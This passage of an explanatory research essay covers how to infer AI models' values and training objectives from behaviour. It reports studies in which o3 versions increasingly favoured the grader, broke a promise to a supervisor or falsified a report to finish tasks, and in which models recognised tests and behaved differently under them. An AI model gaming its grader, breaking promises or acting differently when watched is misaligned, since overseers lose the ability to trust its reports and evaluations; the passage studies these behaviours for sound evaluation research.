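Exchange rates varied most. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest. Noise probably explains some of this variation, because the largest of five noisy estimates would exceed the smallest even if the contexts had no effect. If each rate had an independent random error of 20 per cent, the typical ratio would be about 1.6. Some of the most extreme ratios may come from dividing by utilities close to zero. When Trhlik and colleagues instead compared each outcome with receiving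 $1 million or $100 million, the typical ratio was still about 2.

Their experiments don't show whether the context changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wants to read. In either case, a utility measured with the bare question poorly predicts what the model will choose while writing a Reddit post.

### Good predictions of choices, but not of effort

Even stable utilities may be poor predictors of what a model will work towards. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven models in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 89 per cent in every case.

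The researchers then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other named one it had ranked low. A panel of other language models compared the two pieces without seeing the promised outcomes. Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6.

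The tasks could reveal a difference in effort. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, its work won 77 per cent of the time. When success would fund something harmful, its work won 40 per cent of the time against work with no promised outcome. The fitted utilities therefore describe how these models answer questions about outcomes, but Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that they motivate the models. A small condition number would not have revealed this, because it concerns only the recorded behaviour.

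### A reward recovered from a model's outputs

In the second kind of study, researchers try to recover the reward that developers used in training. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, first trained small language models (135 to 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text. They took the reward from a published toxicity classifier, so they knew what they were trying to recover. For each of 20,000 prompts per model family, they collected one output from before this training and one from after it.

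Nobody asked the model which output it preferred. The analyst assumes that the trained model's output has the higher reward, and in the maximum-entropy version of the method, the forward map gives the probability of that preference as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\tau}},\qquad \Delta=R(\text{after})-R(\text{before})$$

where $\tau$ plays the role of $\alpha$. A constant added to every reward is unidentifiable. If the reward could also depend on the prompt, there would be a separate unidentifiable constant for each prompt. The scale is uncertain too, because each pair appears only once and always with the same winner. If some reward ranks every pair correctly, multiplying it by ten fits even better, so only a penalty or an early end to the fitting keeps the answer finite.

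*Failure-aware* inverse reinforcement learning emphasises pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It adds a second component to the reward to correct these failures, and requires a larger margin or a sharper preference on them. One version identifies failures from the margins alone, and another also uses true toxicity labels.

The table shows results for Pythia-410M. AUC is the chance that the recovered reward scores a randomly chosen preferred output above a randomly chosen rejected one. The STARC distance here runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. The figures after ± show the spread.

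| Method | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Failure-aware margin, true labels | 0.904 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Failure-aware entropy, true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Failure-aware margin, no labels | 0.898 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Failure-aware entropy, no labels | 0.922 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

The table contradicts much of Patel and colleagues' claim that their method recovers the reward more faithfully and with less variation between runs. Without true labels, which an analyst auditing an unfamiliar model would usually lack, both failure-aware methods recover rewards further from the true one than the standard methods do. The spread is larger in all four failure-aware rows. The paper gives no condition number with these results.

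The theory behind the method does not rule out such an outcome. Patel and colleagues prove that extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit, and conclude that ambiguity must fall, but the smaller set may not contain the true reward. For example, if a weight lies between 0 and 10 and its true value is 1, a new constraint that it must exceed 4 removes the true value along with many wrong ones. Similarly, if two outputs are nearly tied, with true rewards that differ by 0.1, requiring a margin of more than 0.8 forces the inferred reward to exaggerate the difference.

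The recovered rewards were still useful for training. Models trained on failure-aware rewards produced toxic text about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4 per cent for the original reward. A recovered reward can therefore separate toxic from harmless text well without accurately matching the original reward.

### Separating objectives that usually agree

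Suppose one model has learned to do what its users want, and another has learned to do what the automated grader rewards. In training, what users want is usually what the grader rewards, so the models behave identically and more ordinary data can't distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two objectives by changing what a model believes about its grader.

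A simple model shows why this works. Let $G$ be 1 if the language model believes the grader favours some feature of its code and −1 if it believes the grader favours the alternative. Let $D$ record the same belief about users or developers. Suppose the log-odds of writing code with the feature are

$$c+gG+dD$$

where $c$ is the model's own habit, and $g$ and $d$ are the weights it gives to the two parties. If $G$ and $D$ are always equal, behaviour reveals only the sum $g+d$. Højmark and colleagues create one copy of the model with $G=1$ and $D=-1$, and another with $G=-1$ and $D=1$. The difference in log-odds between the copies is

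$$(c+g-d)-(c-g+d)=2(g-d)$$

The habit $c$ cancels, and a positive result means the grader has more influence. Changing only the belief about the grader did not work in early experiments, because models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing.

To change each copy's beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned it on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and training manuals. The documents described what each party wanted or required, but not how AI models responded. The features were matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law.

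The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four test environments. The researchers then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Each version needed 36 fine-tuned copies. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training relative to each of the other parties, while the differences among those parties changed comparatively little.

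The researchers also made honesty conflict with finishing the task. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't complete the task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise: grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 ± 0.18 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 ± 0.27 |

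In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. The standard errors are based on about 300 trials per condition and do not include the variation from writing new documents and fine-tuning the model again. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

The intervention also has a side effect. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty. If this lowers the log-odds equally in both copies, it cancels like $c$. The result also depends on how well the model absorbs the new beliefs. If it acts on them only at strength $k$, the difference becomes $2k(g-d)$, and a small result could mean either that the grader has little extra influence or that the fine-tuning failed. Better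 absorption could also make the grader seem more influential in a later version. Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations and found none adequate. The flat results for the other parties are only weak evidence on this point, though, because a difference near zero stays near zero as $k$ increases.

Near-certain behaviour also makes the estimates for language models sensitive to noise. The researchers add one imaginary program with the feature and one without it to avoid infinite log-odds. If none of 300 programs has the feature, the estimated log-odds are −5.7. If one has it, they are −5.0. One tested model almost never used a certain style of error handling in one environment, and its results there have wide intervals.

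### If the model recognises a test

Some models notice when researchers are testing them. In transcripts that Højmark and colleagues chose as examples, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users wanted. Models are less likely to notice a test if researchers change their beliefs by fine-tuning instead of stating the beliefs in the prompt, but they still might.

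The forward map then needs another input, the model's belief about whether it is in a test. Suppose a model sides with the grader 80 per cent of the time in ordinary use and in tests it does not recognise, but 20 per cent of the time in tests it recognises. If it recognises half the tests, it will side with the grader in 50 per cent of them overall, and an analyst who ignores recognition will conclude that the model gives both parties equal weight.

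If the analyst can vary how obvious the test is, and knows how often the model recognises each version as a test, two versions are enough to estimate the model's ordinary behaviour. The estimate is more precise when the recognition rates are further apart. With rates of 50 and 40 per cent, standard errors of 0.02 in the two recorded frequencies give the estimate a standard error of 0.13. With rates of 50 and 10 per cent, its standard error is 0.03. This assumes that the changes to the test affect only recognition.

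Recognition rates are hard to measure because a model's output may not mention that it has recognised a test. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. If a model recognises every forced-choice question as a test, its ordinary objective may have no effect on the recorded choices. No direction of that objective can then be identified, but the zeros will not appear in a derivative matrix that leaves out recognition. The utilities could be consistent, precise and well conditioned, yet describe only how the model behaves in tests.

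### What to report

Trhlik and colleagues propose that claims about a model's values should appear together with the contexts that produced them. A report that lets readers judge the likely drift needs several other things too:

1. The exact version of the model, the full prompts, the settings, and the number of trials for each prompt and order.
2. The behavioural model, the unidentifiable directions and the normalisation, including how the analyst fixed the scale.
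3. The amplification factor and condition number, with their units, and the comparison that the data determine least well.
4. How many choices were unanimous, and what prior, penalty or smoothing kept the estimates finite.
5. The drift from sampling, option order, wording and context, each given separately and in the same units.
6. How well the inferred objective predicts a different kind of behaviour, and not just held-out answers to the same kind of question.
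7. Any evidence that the model recognised the test, and how its behaviour differed when it did.

The summary for the invented option could be short. The model preferred the option in both orders, with log-odds of 2.20 ± 0.24 when it came first and 0.85 ± 0.15 when it came second. The analyst used one wording and one context, and did not check whether the model recognised that it was being tested. These results support a claim about which option the model picks when asked this question, but not about how much it would give up to get it.
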